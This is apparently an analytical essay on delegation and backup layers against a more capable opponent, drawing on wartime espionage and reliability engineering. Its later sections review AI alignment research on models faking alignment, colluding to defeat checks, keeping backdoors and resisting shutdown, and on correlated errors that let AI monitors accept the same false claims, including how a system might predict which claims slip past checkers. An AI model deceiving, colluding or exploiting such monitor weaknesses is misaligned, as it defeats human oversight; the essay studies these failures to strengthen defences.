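If E and e stay the same, delegation lowers the government's expected payoff by eE(1 − α), because the envoy's choice prevails when both of them are informed. Delegation can still benefit the government, because an envoy who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good options. Suppose E is 0.3 and α is 0.8. If the envoy's chance of finding something, e, is 0.4 either way, the government's expected payoff is 0.524 if it keeps control and 0.5 if it delegates. But if being able to make the final decision leads him to work harder and raises e to 0.7, delegating gives the government 0.65.

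The government could instead ask the envoy what he knows and then decide for itself. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares the two approaches. In his leading example, the right decision is a number m that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the envoy knows m, and he would prefer a slightly higher decision, m + b. The government's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and m.

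If the government delegates, the envoy picks m + b and the loss is b². If it ignores him and picks ½, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it asks him for a report, he has a reason to exaggerate and the government knows it, so when b is 0.1, the most he can credibly convey is which of two ranges m lies in. The average loss is then 1/48 + b², or about 0.031, compared with 0.01 under delegation. In this example, delegation beats asking whenever b is small enough for the report to be useful, and it beats ignoring the envoy if b is below about 0.29.

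These models favour delegation, but they treat the difference in aims as fixed and known. A far more capable neighbour may be able to change it by bribing, threatening or replacing the envoy. Suppose a turned envoy always picks 0 or 1, whichever is further from m. The government's average loss is then 7/12, or about 0.58. With b at 0.1, a 13% chance that the neighbour has turned the envoy is enough to make delegating to him worse than ignoring him. The small state's decision therefore depends more on whether it would notice a change in its envoy's aims than on how closely he shares its aims today.

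### The captured radio

During the Second World War, the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that supported resistance movements in occupied Europe, failed to notice that German police had captured one of its radio operators in the Netherlands. The Germans called the affair the *Englandspiel*, or England game. In November 1941 SOE parachuted the saboteur Thijs Taconis and his radio operator, Hubert Lauwers, into the country. An informer betrayed Lauwers, and the police captured him in early March 1942.

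*Operation North Pole*, Time's review of a memoir by Hermann Giskes, the German officer who ran the operation, describes Lauwers sitting at his radio in a police headquarters near The Hague on 15 March. He had agreed to transmit the Germans' text, but he left out the security check SOE had given him, which was to garble every sixteenth letter. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), which draws on British files, reports that he was confident London would notice.

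London instead told him to prepare for the arrival of another agent, whom the Germans captured on 27 March. The Germans used each new prisoner's radio and codes to ask for more people and supplies. SOE radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks," which revealed to the Germans that such checks existed. By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London. SOE had sent 56 agents by that October. German reception parties met 43 of them, and only eight of the 56 survived the war. The Germans also shot down 11 British aircraft involved in the flights.

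SOE kept adjusting to new information, but the Germans were supplying that information. In May 1943 an SOE memo described a Dutch sabotage organisation of 62 cells and about 420 men, equipped and ready for action. The Germans had compromised all of it. Parachuting agents into random fields without telling anyone in the Netherlands would have been cruder, but no reception party would have been waiting for them.

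London needed to know whether Lauwers was free, and the missing errors were meant to signal that he was not. A password would only have confirmed that he was the operator. One missing check is weak evidence of capture, since tired operators forget things, but a few in a row are strong evidence. Suppose SOE had started with a 5% suspicion that the Germans held him, and that free operators forget the check one time in ten while captured ones always omit it. One message without the check raises the suspicion to 34%, a second to 84% and a third to 98%.

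This assumes that the lapses are independent. An operator who had misunderstood his training would make the same mistake every time. London's reminder suggests that it suspected carelessness, an explanation it could have tested. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later recalled noticing that the Dutch messages had none of the coding errors that hurried agents made elsewhere. By his account, he sent a deliberately garbled message that only a skilled cryptographer could have read, and received a reply. His superior told him not to discuss it.

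Lashmar and Staerck report that the head of the Dutch section had learned of serious doubts by July 1942 and ignored them. After that, more than two dozen agents parachuted into German hands. SOE's inquiry later criticised the "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions". The two agents whose escape exposed the operation believed that a traitor in London had helped the Germans, but the British official who reviewed their claim wrote that they had failed to substantiate it.

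Incompetence in one office does not fully explain the failure either. In notes to an article on the affair, the economist Hugh Van Der Mandele writes that psychologists would probably speak of tunnel vision instead of stupidity, and that other SOE sections failed just as badly to heed signs of captured radios. He also notes that SOE had few other successes to show before March 1943. Its rivals in MI6, the foreign intelligence service, wanted to absorb it and used the scandal to try. So the people best placed to discover that the Dutch network was false had strong reasons to hope it was real.

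Contact between agents made the damage worse. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note on German papers from the operation, traces several further arrests to the captured circuits. London used one of these circuits to arrange a new agent, Brutus's, first meeting with a contact listed in the German papers only as P5025. Brutus later asked this contact to get a man safely to Paris. On 23 November 1943 the Germans reported arresting the man, who was carrying a letter from Brutus and a large amount of intelligence material. An agent who landed with no introductions would probably have been safer.

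The warning that finally persuaded London came from two captured agents who escaped in August 1943 and made their way to Britain. Giskes had already used one of his radios to tell SOE that they had gone over to the Germans. The men had no way to prove their loyalty, so the British locked them in Brixton Prison in case the message was true. SOE had by then accepted messages from captured agents for over a year without proof that they were free.

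### Agents who confirmed one another

Britain was doing the same thing to Germany, and more thoroughly. MI5, the British security service, says it turned 120 wartime German agents into double agents. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that through them MI5 "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in Britain from the fall of France until the Allies returned to France in 1944. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that coordinated the agents' reports, so he had an interest in the system's reputation. He wrote his account as an internal report in 1945, when he had access to the files.

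The Germans' own precautions helped expose their spies. An isolated spy may panic or run out of money, so German officers often gave a new arrival the name of someone already in Britain who could help in an emergency. Normally the contact would have improved the spy's chances, but early in the war this person was almost always working for MI5, and so led the British to the new arrival.

MI5 followed the opposite rule with its own double agents, keeping them apart as far as possible so that if one was exposed, it would not compromise the others. It made exceptions when the Germans told one agent to collect money from another, since refusing would have looked suspicious.

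From January 1941 until May 1945, Masterman's Twenty Committee met every week to decide which true facts the double agents could reveal and to keep their reports consistent. The Germans would have become suspicious if the reports contradicted each other on important facts or were too alike.

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. If three agents report the same answer to a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, their agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4³, or 64. If one committee wrote all three reports, the second and third add no evidence. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one weakness disables several supposedly separate protections.

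German headquarters in Berlin formally controlled its spies, but the officers who had recruited them held much of the real authority. An officer's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on the reputation of his agents, so when colleagues doubted an agent, his recruiter became his chief defender. MI5 once deliberately ran a double agent clumsily so that the Germans would realise he was under British control and form a false idea of how such agents behaved, but the Germans went on trusting him.

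Failed predictions didn't expose the agents either. Several agents reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never took place. MI5 expected each such deception to ruin the agent who delivered it. But after years of accurate reports, the Germans found it more plausible that the British had changed their minds, or that an honest agent had mistaken dummy landing craft for real ones, than that he had been lying throughout.

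Germany had sources that the double agents didn't control, including aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages and prisoners of war. For much of the war, the British also believed there were German spies in Britain whom they hadn't found. They therefore checked every message against what such a spy might see, and sent far more true information than they needed to. Masterman regretted this caution as excessive. Their caution is encouraging for anyone sending delegates against a cleverer opponent, because the British limited what they said to guard against spies who didn't exist but whom they couldn't rule out.

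In its own side of the deception, MI5 gave case officers much less freedom than a mission-command army gives subordinates. A case officer knew each agent's life in detail and suggested what he might say, but a competent authority had to approve every message to Germany in writing. Unlike the helmsman, who is alone in his boat and can correct his own mistakes, a double agent who improvised might contradict five others and expose them all. Masterman noticed that British case officers, like their German counterparts, became too attached to their own cases, so he recommended that the heads of the section set the policy for each case.

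He warned that the British had been extraordinarily lucky. They could read enough secret German traffic to see which reports Berlin believed, and after June 1940 a spy could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal. The *Englandspiel* and the Double-Cross System show that a side whose delegates have been turned may not find out for years. They can't show how often opponents turn delegates, because they are among the most spectacular spy stories of the war rather than typical cases.

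### Envoys beyond the occupier's reach

The Baltic diplomats who stayed at their posts after 1940 faced an opponent that controlled their home governments completely. Soviet officials tried to take over their legations, but the ones that survived kept their authority for half a century.

*Latvijas tiesiskās nepārtrauktības aspekti Latvijas Republikas ārlietu dienesta darbībā* (Lerhis, 2016), a study of the Latvian foreign service, describes in more detail the powers that the government gave Zariņš. The foreign minister was to activate them by sending an order to London, but they would take effect automatically if technical problems prevented him from sending it. They did not cover Latvia's missions in the Soviet Union, Germany and four nearby countries. In extraordinary circumstances, Zariņš could pass the powers to Alfrēds Bīlmanis, the envoy in Washington.

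The document did not authorise the envoys to protest on the government's behalf, and nobody told them where the state had deposited its gold and foreign currency abroad. The diplomats later considered the powers limited and incomplete. But because the government had not specified how to use the powers, Zariņš and his successors could usually act as circumstances required, and they protested even though the document had not authorised it.

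SOE went on trusting a radio link after the enemy had captured it, but the Latvian envoys stopped obeying their ministry once the Soviet Union controlled it, and declared their loyalty to the last independent government. They also had authentication that the Soviet Union could not forge. Foreign governments had accredited them before the occupation, knew them personally and could compare their claims with a document from May 1940. Zariņš gave foreign governments copies of his powers, and Bīlmanis sent similar copies to governments in the Americas. The powers mattered in 1941, when Soviet agencies tried to take possession of Latvian ships abroad.

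The envoys rarely depended on secret messages from home, so the Soviet Union had no channel for feeding them false reports like those the Germans had fed SOE. The change of government in Riga was public, so the envoys did not have to detect a subtle deception. The main question was whether they would act on the change.

Authentication was still not enough where a host government gave way. Jonušauskas (2002), in *Lūžio ir iššūkio mėnesiai*, a study of the Lithuanian diplomatic service in 1940 and 1941, reports that Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and France closed the Lithuanian legations under Soviet pressure. Lithuania lost more than half of its legations. The diplomats in Stockholm and Washington served the same government and faced the same opponent, but their fates differed, mainly because of their hosts. Lithuanian diplomats also met in Rome and Bern to organise a national committee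 and a government in exile, but Jonušauskas concludes that neither effort significantly affected the struggle for independence.

This fits Deksnis's judgement that the Baltic states owed their legal survival to foreign governments. Wikiwand's *Baltic Legations (1940–1991)* says all three Baltic governments secretly decided to let heads of legation appoint and recall diplomats if contact was lost. If that is right, Estonia's envoys also had some emergency authority, though apparently less than Zariņš. All three countries kept legations in the United States.

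American support also had limits. Bīlmanis, the only man to whom Zariņš could have passed his powers, died in July 1948. That September, John Hickerson, director of the State Department's Office of European Affairs, considered in a memo, *Possible Appointment of New Latvian Minister*, whether Zariņš could appoint a successor to Bīlmanis. He thought Zariņš's powers were too narrow, since Latvian law required the head of state to appoint a minister with the senate's consent. He recommended accepting a chargé d'affaires, a diplomat of lower rank, and his superior agreed. The legations also depended on Washington for money, because it unblocked Baltic government funds one year at a time.

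Forty years later the three legations were still issuing passports. The Los Angeles Times' *Annexed Baltic States* reported that the Lithuanian envoy, Lozoraitis, himself the son of a Lithuanian diplomat, flew between Washington and Rome because he also represented his country at the Vatican.

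## What backups add when failures are shared or sought out

Lithuania lost more than half of its legations in 1940, but those that stayed open could still speak for the country. Backups offer strong protection when one survivor can do the job, unless they all fail together, and a far more capable opponent will try to make that happen.

### How much each extra layer helps

Suppose the small state keeps three copies of its land register, and each has a 0.1 probability of failing during the crisis. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001. A fourth copy would lower it to 0.0001. The ministers could then make the register as safe as they liked by adding more mediocre copies.

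Real failures are often linked. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, whose three engines all failed in flight. The same kind of maintenance error had left each engine without O-ring seals, so all three lost their oil. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely.

Engineers often estimate the effect of such links with the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes as the most widely used model for the purpose. The beta factor, b, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with all the others. If each of n layers fails with probability q, the probability that they all fail is approximately

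Q = ((1 − b)q)ⁿ + bq.

The first term covers the case where every layer fails for its own reasons, and the second covers the shared cause. With three layers and both q and b at 0.1, Q is about 0.011, roughly eleven times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer lowers Q only to 0.0101, and adding more cannot bring it below bq, which is 0.01, the same figure that two fully independent layers would give.

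A tenth is a realistic value for b. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones 2025), a NASA paper, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at one tenth and finds that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. O'Connor cites a range of 20% to 80% for the contribution of shared causes to the unavailability of safety systems in nuclear reactors. Both figures can be right. In the three-layer example, only a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, but that cause accounts for 93% of the occasions when all three layers fail, because separate failures rarely happen in all three at once.

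The beta-factor model can also overstate the risk, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. In practice it may disable three out of eight. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy*, avoided this assumption in an example about spacecraft communication lines. One line fails once in 1,000 missions. Two independent lines would both fail once in a million, but after allowing for shared causes Harden put the figure at 1 in 14,300. Three lines brought it to 1 in 24,300 and eight to 1 in 233,200, so each later line helps, but far less than the second. Too few rockets have flown to show how often such failures coincide, so Harden used the proportions from nuclear plants.

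Estimating b is also difficult because common-cause failures are rare. The international safety standard IEC 61508 estimates it with a checklist of about 40 questions, such as whether the components are physically separate, use different technology and have different maintenance staff. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals and 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices, such as valves, that carry out the response.

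### When the opponent looks for the shared weakness

These percentages apply to equipment that fails by accident, as when a flood reaches two server halls that happen to stand in the same valley. A hostile neighbour can look up the addresses of both halls and attack both deliberately.

Suppose one firm maintains all the copies of the register, and the ministers correctly estimate that an accident at the firm would destroy every copy in 1% of crises. If the neighbour has a 50% chance of recruiting someone who works there, the probability of losing everything is at least 50%, whether there are three copies or thirty.

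Extra copies may then add little. Suppose destroying one copy costs the neighbour 10 and bribing the maintenance engineer to disable them all costs 25. Eliminating two copies costs it 20. A third copy raises that to only 25, because bribery is cheaper than destroying all three for 30, and a fourth adds nothing. The ministers would do better to spend the money for a fourth copy on a second maintenance firm.

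Rausand separates the root cause of a failure, which explains why one component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. Looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. The ministers can look for these too, but their estimate of b, like their list of the neighbour's replies, covers only what they notice. The opponent can also create a new link, as MI5 did when one committee coordinated the reports of Germany's supposedly separate spies.

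### When a backup is another way in

If five assets each hold independently with probability 0.9, the probability of success depends on how many must hold. If one is enough, it is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999. If all five must hold, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Economists call the first case a best-shot structure and the second a weakest-link structure.

In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) studied a conflict on several fronts in which the defender must win on all of them and the attacker needs only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero, even if it has an advantage on each. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

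A simple contest shows why surrender can make sense. Suppose both sides value victory at 100, the defender must hold every front to win, and each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. With one front, each side spends 25 in equilibrium and the defender wins half the time, for an average gain of 25. With two fronts, each side spends 12.5 on each, and the defender holds both a quarter of the time, so it breaks even on average. With three fronts, the defender loses 6.25 on average, so it would be better off not fighting.

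The same backups can form a best-shot structure for one purpose and a weakest-link structure for another. Imagine that the government has a list of people who will organise resistance after an invasion. It needs only one copy to survive, but it needs every copy to stay secret. Say each copy has a 0.9 chance of surviving and, independently, a 0.9 chance of staying secret:

| Copies | At least one survives | All stay secret |
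|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.729 |

The second copy raises the chance that the list survives by nine percentage points and lowers the chance that it stays secret by nine. The third raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points and lowers the chance of secrecy by 8.1, so it is worth making only if losing the list would be at least nine times as bad as leaking it.

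Delegates with full powers create the same problem. If any of three envoys can sell the state's ships, the neighbour has to turn only one of them. With a 0.1 chance of turning each, it succeeds 27% of the time. Requiring two signatures out of three lowers this to 2.8%, and the envoys can still act if one of them dies. If each also has a 0.1 chance of dying or losing contact, the chance that fewer than two remain is also 2.8%. With a single envoy, the risk of being turned and the risk of being lost would each be 10%. The improvement shrinks if the envoys share an office or a cipher clerk, because their failures are then no longer independent.

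Latvia kept its emergency powers with one envoy at a time. This gave the Soviet Union fewer people to turn, but it left no designated successor after Bīlmanis died.

### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

AI developers have adopted defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how much protection this provides. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, which is worse than using a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

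Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems, or making them behave as intended. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RLAIF replaces most of the human raters with an AI that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a more capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will surpass the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier pieces for weaker AIs, and developers use the results to train a stronger one. In representation engineering, developers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of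 its own.

They compared these with seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- **Cost:** developers refuse to pay for the technique in money or lost performance.
- **Capability jump:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden leap.
- **Early deception:** a model begins pretending to be aligned early in its training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the check.
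- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

Their table gives the following answers to whether each technique is vulnerable:

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
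|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

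The three cheapest training methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have fewer independent layers of protection than it seemed to have. Bad generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Developers have a strong incentive to avoid Scientist AI because it would probably perform much worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

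Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate may expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering should still work if debaters collude or a human can no longer follow their arguments. But according to the paper's table, bad generalisation could defeat both. The paper's discussion omits this weakness of representation engineering. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, since its text allows that AIs working on different subtasks might deceive or collude.

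The two paired techniques can also fail together when no column of the table has a "yes" for both, because the table lists each condition separately. A large jump in capability might produce deception and collusion at the same time. The debaters could then collude while the model misled the tool that was reading its internal activity.

The entries are also judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They left out monitoring and safety testing, which may be good additional layers because they work very differently from training. Some techniques may also be hard to combine. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the usual way of building language models, whereas debate and iterated amplification assume that a model gains its abilities and alignment in the same process. Dung and Mai knew of no highly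 capable system trained with debate.

There is some evidence that existing layers of safeguards are insufficient. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that three standard techniques together could fail to remove a "backdoor", a hidden tendency to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. Determined users can also still get past the layered safeguards on some language models.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

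A natural way to add a layer is to have a second AI model check the first. This helps only if the second model detects errors the first makes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

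Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since two models with little else in common can choose the same tempting wrong answer, as two people can. The reason hardly matters to someone relying on the second model as a backup, because neither model catches the error.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. An applicant needs only one invitation, so this is a best-shot structure. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Part of the difference may be justified, since the models may have correctly agreed that some applicants didn't suit the job.

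Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured it as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without access to the correct answers, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models similar to itself. This remained true after they allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen 41%.

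Goel and colleagues also found that, across 12 pairs of models, a strong model learned more from a weak supervisor on tasks where the two were less alike. But they found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable.

The same pattern appears in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

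n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. By this formula three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

However, the 0.77 overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two careful forecasters who always say 50% will have perfectly correlated errors even if they reached that number through different reasoning. The human figures come from other research, so comparing them with the models' is rough. The three models are also old, though the trend Goel and colleagues found gives little reason to expect newer models to differ more.

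### Choosing models that differ

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance which models will fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

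(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Two texts with a similar structure compress well together and so have a small distance. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that they could predict after shuffling the bytes in each text. The remainder measures how differently the models arrange what they write.

Pairs of models that scored higher on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After adjusting for capability and for how similar the responses were in meaning, the correlation averaged a modest −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Tieman and Markou also adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general, so tempting answers are less likely to explain the result. Once they held this measure fixed, differences in meaning between responses no longer predicted fewer shared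 errors.

They then scored all 501,942 groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable groups. Requiring four of the five models to agree didn't improve on this, since the diverse groups then left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on those they did answer. The gains may be small partly because current models don't differ much, even though the 38 came from 20 providers.

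### Errors that two checkers share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the failure that matters most for a backup checker, in which both models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

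The first term is the share of false claims that both models would accept if their errors were independent, and the second is the share added by correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the error correlation ρ is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both models, more than twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this share only to 8.2%, whereas halving both models' error rates with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

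The researchers tested 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims and compared the models' own answers with those of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After they adjusted both methods to call claims true equally often, pairs of models accepted 13.3% of false claims and pairs of probes accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors.

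With one kind of probe, using models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so a buyer who chooses a second model just because it is a different brand may get very little extra protection.

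Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong but consistent, and the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, after an adjustment for their tendency to say yes, but the test could prove only 2% to 11%.

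A classifier trained to find shared errors did well on familiar material. Of the 10% of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. It was much less reliable on new datasets. A probe trained only to separate truth from falsehood found shared errors better than the classifier did, and Gorbett and colleagues concluded that a stronger reader is the best way to find a weak reader's shared errors. This is of little help to the weaker side in a conflict, which by definition has no access to a checker stronger than its opponent. A chain of overseers in which each AI checks the next has the same problem.

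These rates are also averages over claims that nobody selected to fool the models. If two checkers jointly accept 9% of false claims, an AI system submitting false claims at random would need about 11 attempts on average to get one accepted. A system that could predict which claims the checkers accept might need only one attempt. A low average rate offers little protection unless the checkers can limit attempts or punish failed ones.

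### What independence costs

Making layers less alike can help much more than adding another layer. In the earlier example with three copies of the land register, cutting b from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the probability of losing all three from 0.011 to 0.002. Adding a fourth copy while b stays at 0.1 would reduce the probability of losing every copy only to 0.010. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating layers physically, and avoiding shared power and control.

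Each of these has disadvantages. Harden points out that every extra line on a spacecraft takes up space, adds weight and delays the schedule. Two different designs need two sets of spare parts and trained staff, and engineers have less experience with each. A government that stores its records with three cloud companies must also trust the employees of all three, which is a serious drawback if the records are secret.

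An independent backup can be worth having even if it fails much more often than the first layer. Suppose the first layer fails 10% of the time. If the backup is a second copy of it, and half of each copy's failures come from a shared cause, there is a 5.3% chance that both fail. With an unrelated backup that fails 30% of the time, the chance is only 3%. Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to research, arguing that funders should often prefer a less reliable technique if its weaknesses differ from those of existing ones. They doubt that private companies will pay for the most distinctive techniques, since a company that accepts weaker performance risks falling behind its competitors, and suggest that publicly funded projects might pay for them instead.

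Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve rather than using them all at once. It is unclear, for example, whether current training will lead AI systems to resist being shut down. If it does, developers would benefit from having another training method ready, such as one for POST agents, a proposed kind of AI system designed not to resist shutdown. Keeping that method in reserve would avoid most of the loss in performance it causes until developers needed it. They would still have to notice the resistance while they could shut the existing systems down.

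## When to switch to a fallback, and how to keep it working

A fallback, whether a spare training method or a government in exile, is useful only if the people who need it switch in time. The ministers of the small state could have offices ready abroad and still be captured because they left a day late. They could also abandon the capital needlessly because they believed a false report.

### The switching rule

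Let p be the probability that the current course is compromised, meaning that the neighbour has already defeated it or is about to. Let D be the loss that switching would avert in that case, and C the cost of switching, which the ministers pay whether or not they needed to switch. They should switch when

pD > C, or equivalently when p > C/D.

Suppose flying the cabinet abroad causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 50 if the neighbour is about to seize the ministers. The ministers should leave as soon as the probability of seizure passes 2%. At that threshold, up to 49 in 50 departures will be unnecessary. If they wait until seizure is more likely than not, their threshold is 25 times too high.

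The ministers also need an estimate of p, and a good alarm can mislead them about it. Suppose their alarm goes off on 95% of the days when the neighbour is about to act and on 1% of all other days, and that the neighbour is about to act on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days there are 100 dangerous days, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off on 999 of the 99,900 safe days. The probability of real danger after an alarm is therefore

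95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. Most alarms are false because safe days are so much more common than dangerous ones.

A 9% probability is well above the 2% threshold for flying the cabinet out, but that threshold depends on the stakes. If leaving averted a loss of only 5, the threshold would be 20%, and the ministers should stay and look for more evidence. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability to 90% if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. Waiting for a second alarm makes sense only if the ministers can check before the neighbour can act.

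They can also split the fallback into stages. Sending half the cabinet to the airfield is far less disruptive than flying everyone abroad, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability of needing the fallback, and the ministers can return the same evening.

### How an opponent exploits the alarm

These calculations treat the error rates as fixed, but a capable opponent can change them.

The neighbour might suppress the alarm. With the original figures, a day without an alarm lowers the probability of danger from 0.1% to 0.005%. But if the neighbour bribes the officer in charge so that the alarm goes off on only 5% of dangerous days, a quiet day leaves the probability at almost 0.1%, about 19 times what the ministers believe.

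The neighbour might instead make the alarm useless without tampering with it, by moving troops about at night to provoke false alarms. If the alarm then goes off on 20% of safe days, the probability of danger after an alarm falls to about 0.5%. This is below the 2% threshold, so the ministers would be right to ignore the alarm.

Israel faced this problem in 1973. In the spring it partly mobilised in response to Egyptian preparations, at considerable expense, but no war came. When Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely, and full mobilisation began only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. The spring alarm made the autumn one less convincing, whether or not Egypt meant it as a deception.

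An opponent that knows the trigger can also stop just short of it. Latvia's emergency powers applied only in a war, and the Soviet Union took the country without one. A looser trigger, such as "when the government can no longer act freely", is harder to evade, but someone has to decide whether it has been met, possibly with a Soviet officer present.

Finally, the opponent may want the ministers to switch. If the ministers flee because of the neighbour's false report of mines, D is negative and no value of p justifies leaving. Before acting on an alarm, the ministers should ask whether the neighbour could have caused it and would profit from their response.

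Some switches need no alarm at all. Suppose the neighbour has a 0.1% chance each day of breaking the government's ciphers, each day of reading its messages costs the government 100, and changing the ciphers costs 5. If the government changes them every T days, the neighbour reads messages for an average of T/2 days after each success. The average daily cost is

5/T + 0.001 × 100 × T/2 = 5/T + 0.05T,

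which is lowest when T is 10. A government that changes its ciphers every ten days gives the neighbour no alarm to suppress or fake. This works only for cheap switches, since no cabinet can flee abroad every ten days.

### Orders written before the crisis

Another way to protect a decision from a capable opponent is to make it before the opponent can interfere. On taking office, each British prime minister writes identical "letters of last resort" by hand to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines. A commander may open the letter only if an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to decide instead. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

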